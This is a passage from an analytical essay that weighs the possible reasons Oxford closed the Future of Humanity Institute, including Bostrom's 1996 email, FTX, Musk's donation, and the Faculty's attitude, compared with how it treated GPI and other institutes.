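That phrase came from Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who became one of the movement's harshest critics. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by controlling heredity, and critics saw it in Bostrom's transhumanism and his support for genetic enhancement. Torres was judging FHI's work morally, not explaining why Oxford closed it.

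The student newspaper *Cherwell* also used the phrase in a headline, "Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University". Nothing in the article indicates that Oxford acted on the accusation, though the headline could easily leave that impression. On causes, the article reports what Bostrom and Sandberg said about the Faculty's bureaucracy, including Bostrom's complaint of a "pressure to conform". It later lists the email, Bankman-Fried and Torres's criticism as controversies.

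Only one of these critics proposed a scandal as a cause. *End of the Future of Humanity*, a post on the Center for Genetics and Society's blog, Biopolitical Times, suggested that Bankman-Fried's disgrace "might have affected the University's attitude". The Center had criticised Bostrom since at least 2006. The post presented its suggestion as a guess and did not mention that Oxford had stopped FHI from hiring two years before the disgrace.

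Demarty (2024), a more hostile critic, called FHI's research worthless in *Death in academia*, an article for the Marxist paper Weekly Worker, and wished Bostrom well in his "next pointless sinecure". He considered whether the email might explain the "headwinds" that FHI complained of, but pointed out that the institute had been in trouble long before the email surfaced. He thought FHI's mixture of subjects might simply have been a bad fit for Oxford philosophy, which he described as fusty and highly technical, but admitted that he did not know what had put the philosophers off.

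Some outlets left scandal out of their accounts of the closure. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quoted FHI's closing notice at length and mentioned Musk only as one of several funders. The Decoder, a site that covers AI, followed Sandberg's account and wrote about bureaucracy and university politics.

### Musk's donation

According to Cherwell, Musk gave £1 million in 2015 for research on AI. Ough calls this the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, but he objects to the prominence the Guardian gave it, since Musk donated only once. His objection is reasonable, because Open Philanthropy's 2018 award alone was worth up to thirteen times as much. A headline about an "Open Philanthropy-backed philosopher" would have been more accurate.

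Musk's support went beyond money, since he later called longtermism a "close match" for his own philosophy. Ough wrote in his 2024 article that Musk's enthusiasm became a "reputational hazard" for FHI. But Oxford accepted the donation, and FHI then grew for several years before the freeze. Demarty also places Musk's turn to the far right after the freeze. None of the coverage identifies anyone at Oxford who objected to the money, so there is very little reason to think the donation contributed to the closure.

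### The 1996 email

The email is a more plausible cause, because it led Oxford to take formal action against Bostrom, FHI's director. He sent it at 23 to the mailing list of the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, during a discussion about offensive ways of communicating. He wrote that he liked an "uncompromisingly objective" style, and that a repugnant statement appealed to him more if he thought it was correct. As an example, he gave a sentence asserting that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and said he liked the sentence and believed it was true.

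Bostrom added that he did not dislike Black people or think it right to treat them badly. He wrote that he meant they probably had a lower average IQ. He predicted that most people would hear the sentence as a declaration of hatred, which he spelled out using a racial slur. By his own account, he apologised to the list within 24 hours.

More than 25 years later, Torres found the email. Bostrom heard that Torres was likely to publish it, so he published it himself with an apology, which Sandberg posted on Twitter on 9 January 2023. "I completely repudiate this disgusting email," Bostrom wrote. He said it was deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic healthcare led to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He wrote that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise.

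The apology also drew a good deal of criticism, mostly because Bostrom had repudiated the email without saying plainly that its central claim was false. Demarty complained that Bostrom said the email did not represent his views, then or now, but never said what his views were. Biopolitical Times went further and wrote that he "apparently" still believed the claim. The apology does not show that he did, since he could decline to answer a question about genetics without endorsing the claim, but readers understandably wanted a clearer answer.

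Sandberg defended Bostrom by arguing that standards of offensiveness change over time. The blog rejected this and quoted the sociologist Linsey McGoey, who had written in the magazine Jacobin that the main problem was the worldview behind the email, not its style. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology together as evidence that eugenics was longtermism's real motive. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and a former member told Ough it was "insensitive".

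The University suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated him. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI, and a former staff member described him as "an extreme stickler for rules". FHI's staff wanted to know where they stood, but the University would discuss the institute's position only with its director, Bostrom, who was not allowed to speak on FHI's behalf while suspended.

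In August 2023 the investigation ended in Bostrom's favour. A University representative told him that the University did not consider him a racist or believe that he held racist views, and that it considered his apology sincere. He then returned to his duties. A few months later the Faculty decided not to renew the staff's contracts.

Bostrom told Ough that he asked the University whether the email had anything to do with that decision, and that the University said no. Ough reports that Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom's account, but this adds little, because Oxford gave Ough only its short public statement. The University also had an obvious reason to say no even if some people in the Faculty had the email in mind, since it had just cleared Bostrom and could hardly announce that it was closing his institute over the same affair.

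The dates are better evidence than the denial, because by the time the email surfaced in January 2023, FHI had been unable to recruit freely for about two years and the Faculty had already reviewed its position. When the institute closed, a reader on an effective altruism forum asked whether Bostrom's personal controversies were partly responsible. Someone who had advised a review of FHI's place in Oxford, before the email surfaced, replied that the affair could not have helped FHI win allies but that the relationship was "already highly dysfunctional".

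The affair probably still did some damage. It left FHI without a working director for months when it needed someone to negotiate for it. One researcher who left FHI in January 2023 wrote that by the end they did not want to be associated with the institute, partly for reputational reasons. The email may also have made rescue harder, since any college or department that took FHI in during those months would have been taking on a director under investigation. None of the accounts shows that a possible host withdrew for this reason, but it is more plausible that the email deterred a host than that it caused the freeze, which was already in place.

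### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and had briefly been the world's youngest billionaire. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism and a friend of William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who had founded the movement with Ord. In the summer of 2022 he and his allies were in the Bahamas, planning to give large sums to longtermist causes. Ough writes that every other person at Trajan House, including FHI staff, seemed to be travelling back and forth. Hammond remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant", although Ord was apparently reluctant to get involved.

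FTX collapsed in November 2022 (Ough says October). Customers lost billions of dollars, and the scandal damaged the reputations of those who had been close to Bankman-Fried.

FHI's financial connection to him is less clear than its social one. Demarty counts him among the institute's generous donors but gives no amount, while Ough describes only hopes of future funding. FHI was under a fundraising ban that summer, so it would presumably have needed the Faculty's agreement to accept a large gift.

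The argument that FTX was a cause of the closure rests almost entirely on timing and association. FTX collapsed a year before the Faculty made its decision on contracts, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, at about the time of that decision. Ough writes that "one can imagine the disgruntlement" among the philosophers, but he doesn't report that any of them expressed it.

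There is also good reason to doubt that FTX was a major factor. MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher with the best-known link to Bankman-Fried, worked at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which belonged to the same Faculty. If the Faculty had been closing institutes because of FTX, GPI would have been the more obvious target, but it stayed open for more than a year after FHI closed.

### Did Oxford object to the ideas?

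Another possible explanation is that the Faculty disliked what FHI stood for. The dates fit, because FHI's ideas were well known long before 2020. Some testimony also supports it. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that Oxford took little interest or pride in the movement, and suspected "a personal grudge". One of FHI's alumni wondered whether its success had made others jealous.

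All of this is second-hand, and a low opinion of the institute does not show that anyone planned to close it, since academics often work for decades alongside colleagues whose work they think is bad.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who sympathised with Oxford objected more specifically that FHI's research had drifted into activism, citing a paper that proposed a new national institute for biological security in Britain. Another reader replied that social scientists make policy recommendations all the time, often far more controversial ones. That reply seems right to me about that paper, since a biosecurity proposal written during a pandemic is not a strange thing for a university to publish.

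GPI is a better test. It opened in 2018 to study how to do the most good. EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* records a founding grant of £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists. GPI was therefore close to effective altruism from the start, and it shared its largest known backer with FHI.

GPI's researchers also wrote about much the same subjects. The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists publications on human extinction, AI takeover and the possible consciousness of digital minds. It also lists "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, which cites Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste". It would be odd for the Faculty to house one of the best-known academic defences of longtermism if it could not tolerate the idea.

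The Faculty treated the two institutes very differently. A former FHI researcher pointed out that GPI went on recruiting long after FHI had to stop, even though they shared some funders. GPI could also raise money. Sometime after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two further grants to it, worth £2,395,000 in total, and routed them through a charity and Oxford University. Oxford was evidently still willing to handle this funder's money for this kind of research after FTX collapsed.

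The comparison is limited because the institutes differed in more than their relations with the Faculty. GPI published widely in journals that philosophers and economists respect, such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Econometrica*. It also gave room to sceptics such as David Thorstad, a GPI researcher who published papers arguing that longtermists had overestimated the value of reducing existential risk. The Faculty may have accepted longtermism as a subject for ordinary academic debate while disliking FHI's more speculative and less conventional way of pursuing it. That would still be a kind of hostility, but more to FHI's methods than to its conclusions.

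GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and its own history gives no reason. Before the closure, its outgoing director wrote that funding had become harder to get, but she was leaving for personal reasons and denied that money was the main reason for cutting back one of GPI's programmes. A shortage of funds is a reasonable explanation, but it is only a guess. Evidence that Oxford forced GPI to close because of its subject would make the case for hostility to FHI's ideas much stronger, but there is none so far.

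Oxford also kept the Uehiro Centre, FHI's partner in its work on human enhancement, the subject most exposed to the charge of eugenics. The centre's successor, the Uehiro Oxford Institute (2026), lists the Parfit Memorial Lecture among its staff's recent highlights. GPI used to host this lecture, which encourages philosophers to work on global priorities.

The Human-Centered AI Lab is a weaker comparison than it first appears. Ough says Oxford announced it within four months of closing FHI, but the university's news listing dates the announcement to 5 September 2024, nearly five months after the closure. The University of Oxford's *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab* promises "big-picture thinking" but otherwise describes a lab unlike FHI, with a "philosophy-to-code pipeline" in which philosophers and engineers would build ideas such as reason, decentralisation and human autonomy into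 AI software. The Faculty of Philosophy's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab* compares this pipeline to the long-established path from philosophy into law. Neither announcement mentions existential risk.

The lab did not need FHI to close, either. According to Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024), it began as part of the Institute for Ethics in AI, which the Faculty had housed since 2020. Its money came from the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, whose founding fellows include Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The Faculty was clearly willing to take a technology entrepreneur's money and to work with engineers on the future of AI, though in this case the director, Philipp Koralus, was already one of its own philosophers.
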